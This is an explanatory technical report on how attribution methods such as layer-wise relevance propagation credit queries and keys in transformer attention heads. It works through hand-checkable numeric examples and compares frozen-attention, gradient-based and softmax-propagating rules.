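# Attributing relevance to queries and keys in transformer attention

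## What are queries, keys and relevance?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a text or an image as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of the image) and represents each token as a vector of numbers. Most large language models are transformers. Information moves between tokens in the attention layers. For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the first token draws from the second, and the second token's value is the content it draws.

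Attribution means estimating how much each part of a network's input, or each activation inside the network, contributed to a particular output. In an attention layer, this includes explaining both what the layer carried from one token to another and why it took that content from those tokens rather than others. Many attribution methods cover only the first. They treat the attention weights as fixed numbers, so queries and keys, which affect the output only through those weights, get no credit. To judge whether that matters, we need the arithmetic of a single attention head and a definition of credit precise enough to test.

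### One attention head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and built its attention layers out of heads, small units that run side by side. To follow one head, stack the vectors of all tokens as the rows of a matrix X. The head multiplies X by three learned weight matrices:

Q = X W_Q,  K = X W_K,  V = X W_V

Row i of Q is the query of token i, and row i of K and row i of V are its key and value. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each token vector had 512 entries, each layer had eight heads, and each head's queries, keys and values had 64 entries each.

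Next the head compares every query with every key:

S = QKᵀ / √d_k

The entry S_ij is the attention score, the dot product of token i's query and token j's key divided by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d_k because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so with 64 entries it is typically about 8 away from zero. Two tokens whose scores differ by 8 would split the attention 0.9997 to 0.0003. At such extremes the softmax, which is applied next, has a slope close to zero, so training can barely adjust the scores.

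The softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that sum to one:

A_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_m exp(S_im)

A_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and the table A is the head's attention pattern on this input. A score can take any value and depends on one query and one key. The corresponding weight also depends on every other key in the row, so an increase in one weight reduces the total of the others. Models that generate text from left to right set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

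Last, the head averages the values with these weights:

O = AV,  or for a single token,  o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

The layer then joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one further weight matrix.

W_Q and W_K are learned parameters that stay the same for every prompt, while Q and K are activations that the head computes from each input. Credit for a particular answer belongs to the activations, since the same W_Q can produce a query that strongly affects the answer on one prompt and a query that barely affects it on another. The weights determine what the head can match in general, which is a separate question.

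### The value path and the query-key path

Writing the head's output in terms of X alone shows where the input enters:

O = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_k) · X W_V

X occurs three times. The last occurrence is the value path, through which the input supplies the content that the head carries. The two occurrences inside the softmax are the query-key path, through which the input determines where the head attends. A tutorial on the forum LessWrong, *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, divides each head the same way, into a "QK circuit" that produces the attention pattern and an "OV circuit" that determines what the head carries.

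Suppose a sentence mentions "Marie" and "Pierre", and at the later word "she" an attention head draws on "Marie". The value path accounts for the information about Marie that reaches "she". The query-key path, which compares the query at "she" with the keys at the two names, accounts for why the head draws on "Marie" rather than "Pierre". A token can matter on only one of these paths. For example, a token whose value is zero adds no information, but if its key matches the query well, it takes weight away from every other token and so changes the output.

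For a small change in the input, the product rule of calculus separates the two routes:

dO = A · dV + dA · V

The first term is the change in content with the attention pattern held constant, and the second is the change in the pattern with the content held constant. A method that freezes attention sets dA to zero, so it keeps only the first term.

The rest of the discussion uses an attention head small enough to check by hand. One query position attends to two tokens, and every vector has a single entry, so d_k = 1 and dividing by √d_k changes nothing. The query is q = 2.

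| Token | Key | Value | Score | Attention weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.119 | −0.119 |

The scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 0 = 0. Their exponentials are 7.389 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 8.389, gives weights of 0.881 and 0.119. The output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762. With these two values, the output could have been anything between −1 and 1, and it is near the upper end because of the query and the keys.

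### Relevance and conservation

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from individual features. The prediction is one number, usually the logit of a class or of the next token (the model's raw score for it before conversion to a probability). Relevance is the share of that number that a method credits to an input or an internal activation, and it can be positive or negative. In text classification, a word can count for a class, count against it, or have little bearing on it (*What is relevant in a text document?*).

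Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), computes such shares by running through the network backwards. It starts at the output with the number to be explained and hands that amount down, layer by layer, by a fixed rule for each operation. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, write the amount that passes from neuron j down to neuron i as R_i←j. A neuron that feeds several others collects from all of them:

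R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

The rules should neither create relevance nor lose it on the way. This is conservation:

Σ_i R_i (lower layer) = Σ_j R_j (upper layer)

If conservation holds at every layer, the relevances of the input tokens sum to the output, so each score can be read as a fraction of it. For example, a relevance of 2 is a quarter of a logit of 8. But conservation constrains only the total. For an output of 5 and two inputs, the splits (6, −1), (5, 0) and (0, 5) all conserve relevance, and at most one of them describes the model well. Achtibat and colleagues therefore ask that a rule also approximate the behaviour of the operation it propagates relevance through.

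For a linear layer the standard choice is the ε-rule, which divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input added to that neuron. If neuron j computes z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij, then

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))] · R_j

where ε is a small positive number. Take one neuron with inputs x = (3, 1) and weights w = (2, −1). The inputs add 6 and −1, so z = 5. If the neuron is itself the output, its relevance is 5, and with ε close to zero the rule returns 6/5 × 5 = 6 for the first input and −1/5 × 5 = −1 for the second. They sum to 5, as conservation requires. With ε = 0.01 the shares are 5.988 and −0.998, and the missing 0.01 has gone into ε.

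That small loss makes the scores more stable. If the contributions were 6 and −5.9, z would be 0.1, and without ε a relevance of 1 from above would be split into 60 and −59. The total is right, but the individual scores are enormous. An ε of 0.1 halves both scores, but half the relevance is lost. A constant (bias) term in the layer also takes a share, which Achtibat and colleagues count as preserved in the bias rather than lost.

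LRP computes relevance layer by layer from the output back to the input, so it scores the intermediate activations without extra work. Assigning relevance to these activations is called latent attribution. It is the only kind of attribution that applies to queries and keys, because they are neither inputs nor outputs of the model. Methods that alter activations and rerun the model can also score intermediate activations, but they have to repeat the procedure at each layer.

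The ε-rule covers the projections that produce Q, K and V, but not the softmax or the two products of activations, QKᵀ and AV. Variants of LRP handle these steps differently. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and propagates all relevance through the values, whereas AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys.

### Three tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model behaves when someone changes the parts the explanation credits. There are no known true relevances to check against, and methods differ considerably. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn that the several measures of faithfulness are not equivalent, and that a method at the top of one ranking is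 often at the bottom of another. Checking that the scores sum to the output does not help much, since a method with conservation built in passes automatically.

Relevance scores can be tested by removing inputs in order of relevance. The tester replaces tokens one at a time with a neutral baseline value, such as zeros, and records the model's output after each step. The output should fall faster when the most relevant tokens are removed first than when the least relevant are. Achtibat and colleagues score a method by the area between the two output curves. In the linear example, the output starts at 5. Removing the first input and then the second changes it to −1 and then 0, so the average of the three outputs is 1.33. In the opposite order, the outputs are 5, 6 and 0, with an average of 3.67. The difference is 2.33, and a method that ranked the two inputs in the wrong order would get −2.33.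 Random relevance scores should give a result near zero, and Achtibat and colleagues measured 0.01 for an image classifier.

This test can show that a method ranks inputs sensibly, but it does not check the size of the scores, so relevances of 100 and 99 would have done as well here as 6 and −1. It also does not test queries and keys separately from values. Removing tokens changes all three together, so a good result supports the token scores and only indirectly the latent scores behind them. The output may also drop just because a text with half its tokens blanked out is unlike the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe one remedy, which is to retrain the model on the reduced inputs before measuring. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the tester is then no longer examining the original model.

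**Agreement with leave-one-out.** Here the tester removes a single input, notes the change, puts it back and goes on to the next:

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x without i)

The comparison is then a correlation between these changes and the relevance scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) uses leave-one-out as its reference because it depends only on the function that the model computes. Two programs that return the same outputs get the same scores, even if their internal arithmetic differs. Leave-one-out needs one run of the model per feature, or a thousand runs for a thousand-token prompt, so a method that needs only a single backward pass is an attractive substitute. For a purely linear network, the substitute is exact. In the example above, removing the first input lowers the output by 6 and removing the second raises it by 1, which matches the ε-rule's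 scores.

Unlike the removal curves, this test takes the relative size of scores into account. Its weakness is that it measures the effect of each input separately. If two tokens carry the same information, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. If the output is the product of two inputs that both equal 1, removing either one reduces it to 0, so the scores sum to 2 although the output is 1. No method that conserves relevance can reproduce those totals, though multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor doesn't change a correlation. A mismatch with leave-one-out is therefore evidence against a method mainly when inputs are neither redundant nor multiplied together, and attention multiplies inputs throughout.

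The third test changes an internal activation that a method has scored as relevant. The tester switches the activation off or replaces it, runs the rest of the network, and looks at the output. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a small language model, with a prompt about where ice bears live, which the model completed with "Arctic". Their relevance scores pointed to a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. For another prompt, about children and sugar, a neuron in layer 18 had scored as most relevant to predicting "sweets". When they switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the sugar neuron, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Amplifying another neuron in layer 17, linked to dryness, produced "desert".

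Only this test can directly check the credit given to a query or key. Switching an activation off tests whether the original answer depended on it, while amplifying one shows only that it can change the output. That may be equally true of a neuron that had no part in the original answer, as the sugar neuron presumably had none in "Arctic". The demonstration also rests on a few chosen neurons, all in the feed-forward layers between attention layers. The corresponding experiment on a head would replace a query, let the softmax compute new weights, and measure the change in the output. The experimenter would have to choose the replacement, and a query of zeros is not neutral because it makes all scores equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly over every token it can attend to.

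## Why do queries and keys receive no relevance when attention is held constant?

Freezing attention leaves the model's output unchanged, but the backward pass treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, so every query and key receives a relevance of zero.

### The zero follows from the chain rule

With the attention pattern A fixed, the head's output o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j is linear in the values, and its derivative with respect to v_j is just A_ij. The query q_i does not appear in the formula at all. It can affect o_i only by changing the weights, so its derivative is

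∂o_i/∂q_i = Σ_j v_j (∂A_ij/∂q_i)ᵀ

Treating A as constant sets ∂A_ij/∂q_i to zero for every j, so the whole sum is zero. The same happens with the keys. Gradient × input multiplies each activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it, so it gives queries and keys zero relevance, however large they are.

LRP gives the same result. With A fixed, the product AV is an ordinary linear layer whose weights are the attention weights and whose inputs are the values. The ε-rule, with ε left out, divides the relevance of each output entry by entry:

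R(v_j) = Σ_i (A_ij v_j / o_i) · R(o_i)

The contributions A_ij v_j add up to o_i, so the values take all the relevance and none remains for the queries and keys.

In the two-token head with a query of 2, keys of 1 and 0, and values of 1 and −1, the output was 0.762. The table compares three ways of scoring the five activations that produced this output. The first method sets one activation to zero and records how far the output falls.

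| Activation | Fall in output when set to zero | Relevance, attention frozen | Gradient × input, attention not frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query (2) | 0.762 | 0 | 0.420 |
| First key (1) | 0.762 | 0 | 0.420 |
| Second key (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First value (1) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Second value (−1) | −0.119 | −0.119 | −0.119 |
| Sum | 2.285 | 0.762 | 1.602 |

For the values, frozen attention matches the effect of removal exactly. For the query and the first key it gives zero, although setting either of them to zero removes the whole output. (The output disappears completely because equal attention to 1 and −1 averages to nothing. With other values something would be left, but the frozen scores of the query and keys would still be zero.)

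The relevances sum to the output, so a conservation check would not detect a problem. The method would assign zero relevance to any query, so the zero is not evidence that a particular query is unimportant.

### Early rules for the softmax

The first attempts propagated relevance through the whole attention layer. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applied LRP to translation models with attention to compute how much each context word contributed to a hidden state. Two variants for transformers followed in 2020. To propagate relevance from a head's output back to its queries and keys, such a method needs one rule for the product AV and another for the softmax.

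Multiplying the attention weights A by the values V causes double counting. If the ε-rule treats A as the weights, the values receive all the relevance, and if it treats V as the weights, the attention weights receive it all. Applying the rule both ways in the example gives each side 0.762, which adds up to twice the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, showed that matrix products break conservation this way, and they rescaled the two totals to sum to the relevance arriving at the product's output. In the example, this halves both sides, leaving 0.44 and −0.06 on the two attention weights.

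The softmax is harder to handle because when all N scores in a row are zero, every attention weight is still 1/N. Part of each weight is therefore a constant that does not depend on the scores, yet strict conservation requires all of the relevance to go to the scores.

One solution is the identity rule, in which each score receives the relevance of its own attention weight. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this rule to Chefer and colleagues. They also assume that Ding and colleagues used it, since Ding's 2017 paper skips non-linear activation functions and does not discuss the softmax.

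Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) took a different approach in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. They wanted to measure how much a translation depends on the source sentence and how much on the words already translated, which requires shares that sum to a fixed total. They approximated the softmax by a straight line (a first-order Taylor expansion around zero) and divided the constant part equally among the scores. In the example, the constant part of the first attention weight is 0.5, so each score gets 0.25. The first score gets another 0.21 for its actual influence. The second score is zero, so it gets nothing more, but its 0.25 is still 35% of that weight's total relevance of 0.71.

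Both rules can thus assign relevance to a score of zero, which causes a problem in the next backward step, when the method divides that relevance among the entries of the query and the key. Suppose the query is (2, 1) and the second key is (1, −2), ignoring the division by √d_k. The entries contribute 2 and −2, so the score is zero. The ε-rule divides each contribution by the score plus ε. If ε is one millionth and the score's relevance is −0.06, the two entries get relevances of about −120,000 and 120,000, even though the head's output is only 0.762.

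In the one-entry version of the head, the second score is zero only because its key is zero, so there is no contribution to magnify and the relevance disappears. Real heads have dozens of entries per query, so scores close to zero usually come from large contributions that cancel.

Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the language model Llama 2-7b. They gave it a passage from the Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, asked how high the 1922 expedition had climbed, and computed relevances for one correct digit of the answer. With the identity rule, or with the constant divided equally, positive and negative relevances reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With frozen attention, or with their own softmax rule, all relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

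That comparison used a single prompt and replaced only the softmax rule, keeping AttnLRP's rules for every other layer, so it does not test the earlier methods as published. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions in linear steps, so the 2 and −2 above would not have cancelled in their method. However, Achtibat and colleagues report that the complete variants of 2020 were also unstable in preliminary experiments, so they left those variants out of their main comparison.

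Ignoring the constant part is no safer. Without its constant, the linear approximation of the second attention weight is −0.21, whereas the weight itself is 0.119. Dividing by a number with the wrong sign reverses the sign of the relevance, so evidence for an answer can appear as evidence against it.

Chefer and colleagues did not use the relevance of queries and keys in their final explanation. They multiplied the relevance of each attention weight by the weight's gradient, kept the positive results, averaged them over the heads, and combined the results across layers. This shows which links between tokens mattered for the output, but not which properties of the query and the key produced those links.

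### Gradient × input does not conserve relevance

Gradient × input avoids dividing by small numbers. It needs no special rule for the softmax, because the derivative already accounts for it. But as the table shows, its scores for the example sum to 1.60, more than twice the output.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that this is a general property of attention heads. They treated gradient × input as a form of LRP, which let them check conservation one component at a time. If f is the model output being explained, their result for a head can be written as

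Σ R(inputs) = Σ R(outputs) + 2 Σ_i Cov_i(score, value) · ∂f/∂o_i

Cov_i is the covariance between the scores in row i and the values, with that row's attention weights as probabilities. It is positive when the tokens with higher scores also have higher values. In the example, the weighted averages are 1.762 for the scores, 0.762 for the values, and 1.762 for their products. The covariance is therefore 1.762 − 1.762 × 0.762 = 0.420, and twice this is the surplus of 0.84.

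The covariance appears twice, once through the query and once through the keys, because a score is the product of the two and gradient × input assigns the score's full effect to each. The values already account for the entire output. Ali and colleagues state the result for scores and inputs that average zero, but the equation holds without that assumption because the two extra terms in their general derivation are already covariances.

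The error can go in either direction. If the two values were 1 and 3, the head would attend mostly to the smaller one. The output would be 1.238, the covariance −0.420, and the relevance scores would sum to 0.398. An explanation of the whole model therefore gives some heads too much relevance and others too little, depending on how their attention scores covary with their values.

They found a more severe failure in layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides them by their standard deviation. If all the activations double, the standard deviation doubles too, and the result is practically unchanged. The derivative in that direction is therefore close to zero. The fraction of relevance that survives the step is

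ε / (ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is here a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, about a millionth gets through.

### Why Ali and colleagues froze attention

Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants when computing the explanation. Attention and layer normalization then become linear, and the standard LRP rule for linear layers conserves relevance. They note that the sequence supplying the queries becomes disconnected as a result and implicitly gets a relevance of zero. The method is now known as CP-LRP, after the "conservative propagation" in the paper's title.

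The method is also easy to implement. The detach() command in deep-learning software makes the backward pass treat a number as a constant. Using it in every attention head and normalisation layer makes ordinary gradient × input produce the LRP scores. On short film reviews, an explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient × input, because the backward pass has less to compute.

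Recurrent networks process a text one word at a time and multiply signals by gates, numbers that control how much of a signal passes. An older rule for these networks, called "signal-take-all", gives the signal all the relevance and the gate none. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that freezing attention is equivalent to this rule, with the value as the signal and the attention weight as the gate. ALTI-Logit (Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) also holds attention constant. Arras and colleagues describe freezing as one of the simplifying assumptions that such methods make to split a logit into parts that sum to it.

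Ali and colleagues first checked whether relevance scores sum to the model's output, a property called conservation, in one model for the sentiment of film reviews and another for handwritten digits. When they held attention and normalisation constant, the sums nearly matched the outputs, and they attributed the small deviations to bias terms. With plain gradient × input, the sums did not match the outputs, and for the digits the two were almost anticorrelated. Because the comparison changed attention and normalisation together, it cannot show how much of the failure came from the attention heads.

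Their faithfulness experiments did separate the two. They started from an empty input, restored the tokens (or, for digits and molecules, the nodes of a graph) from most to least relevant, and tracked the model's probability for the correct class. A larger area under the resulting curve means the explanation ranked the important parts higher.

| Task | Gradient × input | Attention frozen | Normalisation frozen | Both frozen |
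|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Molecules (BACE) | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Dialogue, sentiment (Meld-S) | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
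| Dialogue, emotion (Semaine) | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| Average | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.777 | 0.783 |

Freezing both attention and the normalisation layers gave the best result on every task, but most of the gain came from normalisation. Freezing attention alone raised the average by 0.009, though scores fell slightly on two tasks and did not change on a third. Freezing normalisation alone raised the average by 0.049. Once normalisation was frozen, freezing attention as well improved all nine results, by 0.006 on average. The published results have no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

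A second experiment removed the least relevant parts first and measured how far the output moved from its original value. Freezing attention alone gave smaller errors than gradient × input on six tasks and larger ones on three. Adding it to frozen normalisation again helped on all nine.

The models were small by current standards, and Arras and colleagues note that the early implementation used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, with ordinary gradients in the feed-forward layers. A more important limitation is that the experiments compare giving queries and keys no relevance only with giving them the inflated amounts from gradient × input. Giving them none produced slightly better token rankings, but the experiments did not test a stable rule that assigns them a sensible amount. That comparison became possible only in 2024 with AttnLRP, which mostly performed better than assigning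 no relevance.

### What frozen attention explains and what it leaves out

Holding attention constant works well for the limited question of which content produced the output, given where each head attended. Relevance passes from a value back through W_V to the token's vector, then to whatever wrote that content into the vector, including feed-forward neurons and heads in earlier layers. For example, a neuron that adds the idea of cold to the vector for "ice" can receive relevance for the answer "Arctic" if later heads carry that idea as content.

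A token whose query receives no relevance can still receive it through its value or through the skip connection, which adds the attention layer's input to its output. Holding attention constant leaves out only what the token contributed by affecting the attention weights.

In the sentence about Marie and Pierre, suppose an earlier layer marked "Marie" as a woman's name, and the key at "Marie" matched the query at "she" because of this mark. If the head then passes on only the name, not the mark, the mark gets no relevance from this head, even though the head might have attended to "Pierre" without it.

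Holding attention constant also hides the influence tokens have by competing for attention. If the second value in the example were 0 instead of −1, the output would be 0.881, and frozen attention would assign the second token no relevance. But without that token, the first would receive all the attention and the output would be 1, so the second token's presence lowers the output by 0.119.

Frozen attention also can't distinguish between heads that produce the same attention weights for different reasons. A query of 1 with keys of 5 and 3 gives the same weights as a query of 2 with keys of 1 and 0, because only the difference between the scores matters. One head might attend to a token because of its meaning and another because it is the previous word. If their attention weights and values are the same on a given input, their frozen explanations at that layer are identical.

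Queries and keys depend on what the model computed in earlier layers, so when they receive no relevance, none passes through them to the neurons and heads that shaped them. If a single neuron in an earlier layer supplied the query of 2 in the example and did nothing else, it would also receive zero relevance, even though switching it off would remove the whole output. Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns constant also omit this influence through queries and keys.

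## What makes the influence of queries and keys hard to measure?

Propagating credit back through the softmax, instead of freezing attention, gives queries and keys some relevance. But that relevance can be a thousand times too small, and part of it depends on how the model is parameterized. The two-token head below illustrates both problems with figures calculated for this report, not taken from published results.

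### Saturation

The formulas in this part follow a single query, so they drop its index i. Raising one score S_j increases the numerator of A_j, but it also increases the sum of exponentials that divides every weight in the row. Differentiating gives two cases:

∂A_j/∂S_j = A_j (1 − A_j)

∂A_m/∂S_j = −A_m A_j  for m ≠ j

Together these derivatives form the Jacobian of the softmax. Multiplying each one by the value of its token and adding up gives the effect of the score on the head's output:

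∂o/∂S_j = A_j v_j − A_j Σ_m A_m v_m = A_j (v_j − o)

A score therefore has a large derivative only if its token has some weight and its value differs from the head's current output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression to carry credit back to queries and keys. For the first score in the example, the expression equals 0.881 × (1 − 0.762) = 0.210, and multiplying by the score of 2 gives 0.420.

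If the query rises from 2 to 10, the scores become 10 and 0, the first weight rises to 0.99995, and the output is 0.9999. The derivative shrinks to about 0.00009, so gradient × input assigns the first score a relevance of only 0.0009. Yet setting the first key to zero still makes the two scores equal and lowers the output to 0, a fall of 1.0.

| Query | First attention weight | Gradient × input, first score | Fall in output with the first key at zero |
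|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.393 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.066 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 | 1.000 |

For small scores, gradient × input is close to the real effect. As the match between query and key gets stronger, the real effect keeps growing but gradient × input falls toward zero, so it assigns the least relevance to the heads with the most concentrated attention. Achtibat and colleagues note that the derivative their own softmax rule uses also vanishes as a weight approaches 1.

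Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe the shape behind these numbers. If only one key varies, its weight is a sigmoid of its score, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends:

A_j = 1 / (1 + exp(c − S_j)),  with  c = log Σ_{m≠j} exp(S_m)

A derivative taken on the flat upper end of the softmax curve does not reflect the steep part below. Kramár and colleagues met this problem while studying attribution patching, a fast estimate of the effect of replacing an activation with its value on a second, reference prompt. The estimate multiplies the change in the activation by the derivative on the original prompt. When the reference value is zero, this equals gradient × input with the sign reversed.

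Kramár and colleagues compared these estimates with the effects of replacing the activations in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. The estimates ranked many important components far too low, especially queries and keys. Many of the components they missed could change an attention weight considerably, which fits saturation as the cause. When they recomputed the softmax exactly instead of approximating it, they missed far fewer.

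*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that the error of attribution patching comes mainly from the response of the later layers, not from the nonlinearity at the component itself. The two findings are compatible if the softmax is the main source of error for queries and keys and the later layers are the main source for other components. If the later layers are also the main source for queries and keys, computing the softmax exactly fixes only a minor part of the error.

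The curve is flat at its lower end, so the derivative can miss tokens that the head ignores. With a query of 10, the second token has a weight of 0.000045. Raising its score by 10 would bring its weight to one half, but the derivative predicts an increase of only 0.00045. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α), which here is 10. In that paper's setting, replacing a whole internal state with the state from another prompt does not produce such a change, though adding a trained direction can. In its measurements, replacing whole states kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. Neglecting the flat lower end may therefore cause little error when the replacement comes from an ordinary prompt, but a large error when someone has optimised it.

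Straight-line estimates can also be too large. You et al. warn that when scores are high but similar, attention looks flat even though a single input can matter greatly. If the query is 10 and both keys are 1, both scores are 10 and the output is 0. Setting the first key to zero lowers the output by 1, but gradient × input gives that key 10 × 0.5 = 5.

### Competition between tokens

Because tokens compete for attention, deleting one of them changes the weights of all the others. A short derivation, made here from the definition of the softmax, gives the fall in the output when someone deletes token j:

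o − o(without j) = [A_j / (1 − A_j)] · (v_j − o)

The effect of deleting a token is the derivative above divided by 1 − A_j. The two are almost equal for a token with a small weight. For the first token in the example, the effect of deletion is 8.4 times the derivative, and with a query of 10 it is about 22,000 times.

Deleting the first token lowers the output from 0.762 to −1, a fall of 1.762, which is more than twice the original output. Half of the fall, 0.881, comes from losing the token's own content. The other half arises because the second token, whose value is −1, then receives all the attention. If the second value were 0, deletion would lower the output by only 0.881, and if it were 1, deletion would not change the output. The measured importance of a token therefore depends on which token replaces it, even if its own key, value and attention weight stay the same.

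Removing a token that strongly matches a query may not change the output, because attention can shift to another token with the same value. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. In their example, three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two from the softmax leaves the output at 1, because the other takes its weight. The output changes only if both are removed.

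In the running example, adding an exact copy of the first token gives scores of 2, 2 and 0, weights of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and an output of 0.873.

| Intervention | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| First key set to zero | 0.086 |
| Key of the copy set to zero | 0.086 |
| Both set to zero | 0.540 |

Before the copy existed, setting the first key to zero caused a drop of 0.762. Gradient × input for that key has also fallen, from 0.420 without the copy to 0.119 with it, even though the token itself hasn't changed.

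Edin and colleagues proved that such a gradient has to be small. They rewrote the derivative of the model output f with respect to a score as a sum of comparisons:

∂f/∂S_j = A_j Σ_{k≠j} A_k (g_j − g_k),  with  g_k = ∂f/∂A_k

If every token with a noticeable weight contributes equally to f, the differences between their contributions are zero, and the only terms left involve tokens with almost no weight. Raising S_j adds exactly as much weight to token j as it takes from the others, so the gains and losses in f cancel. Self-repair has been reported on all inputs and in all the language models tested.

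Under saturation, the gradient was a poor estimate because it was tiny even though removing the key had a large effect. With a duplicated token, removing one key does have little effect, so whether a small score is wrong depends on what it should measure. Edin and colleagues consider it misleading, using an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: if two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal, stopping one soldier at a time makes both look innocent. The score of 0.086 correctly measures the effect of removing one key. But explaining why the head produced 0.873 requires changing both keys together, and there are too many possible groups of tokens to try them all.

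### Output without a match

A head still outputs the average of its values when all its scores are equal, because each of the N tokens gets a weight of 1/N. If we add 2 to both values in the two-token head, they become 3 and 1 and the output becomes 2.762. With a query of zero, the output would still be 2, so the query and keys account for at most the remaining 0.762.

A method that conserves relevance has to distribute all 2.762. If it splits this equally between the values and the attention weights, the weights receive 1.381. Passing all of that on to the scores would credit them with nearly twice what the match between query and keys added. You et al. call the uniform attention a structural bias, meaning that it is default behaviour rather than evidence from any input.

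AttnLRP leaves part of the relevance in a constant term for this reason, and Jantsch and colleagues follow its approach. Their method can otherwise preserve total relevance, but they accept a loss at the softmax to keep the scores stable.

The default weight depends on the token's position. In a model that reads from left to right, the tenth token can attend to ten tokens, so its default weights are 0.1 each. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1 and its query, however large, has no influence on the output of any attention head.

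Uniform attention is also only one possible baseline. In the original example, replacing the query of 2 with 0 lowers the output by 0.762, replacing it with 1 lowers it by 0.300, and replacing it with −2 lowers it by 1.523. Kramár and colleagues take the replacement from a reference prompt, which guarantees a query that the model can produce. The attribution then describes the difference between two prompts, so a query that is decisive against one reference may be irrelevant against another that produces nearly the same query.

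### Many descriptions of the same head

Adding the same vector c to every key raises all scores of a query by the same amount, q · c, and the softmax cancels it. The following check is a derivation made here. Adding 0.5 to both keys in the example changes the keys from 1 and 0 to 1.5 and 0.5, and the scores from 2 and 0 to 3 and 1. The attention weights and the output stay the same, but the credit for the keys does not:

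| | Original keys (1, 0) | Shifted keys (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Gradient × input, first key | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input, second key | 0 | −0.21 |
| Fall in output with the first key at zero | 0.762 | 1.224 |
| Fall in output with the second key at zero | 0 | −0.144 |

The derivatives are the same in both columns, 0.42 for the first key and −0.42 for the second, but gradient × input multiplies them by different keys, so each key's score differs between the columns. The total for the two keys remains 0.42, because the derivatives sum to zero and a shift common to both keys cancels out. Setting a key to zero has the same problem, since zero has no special meaning for a key. Replacing a key with one from another prompt avoids the problem, because the shift applies to both the original and the replacement and leaves their difference unchanged.

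Such shifts can occur in real models, because a bias term in the layer that produces the keys adds the same vector to every key. In a head without rotary position encoding, two models that differ only in this bias have the same attention pattern on every input, yet an explanation can assign different relevance to their keys.

Queries and keys also allow a joint change of coordinates. Take any invertible matrix M with d_k rows and columns, and replace Q by QM and K by KM⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M, transposed. The scores stay the same:

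(QM)(KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = Q M M⁻¹ Kᵀ = QKᵀ

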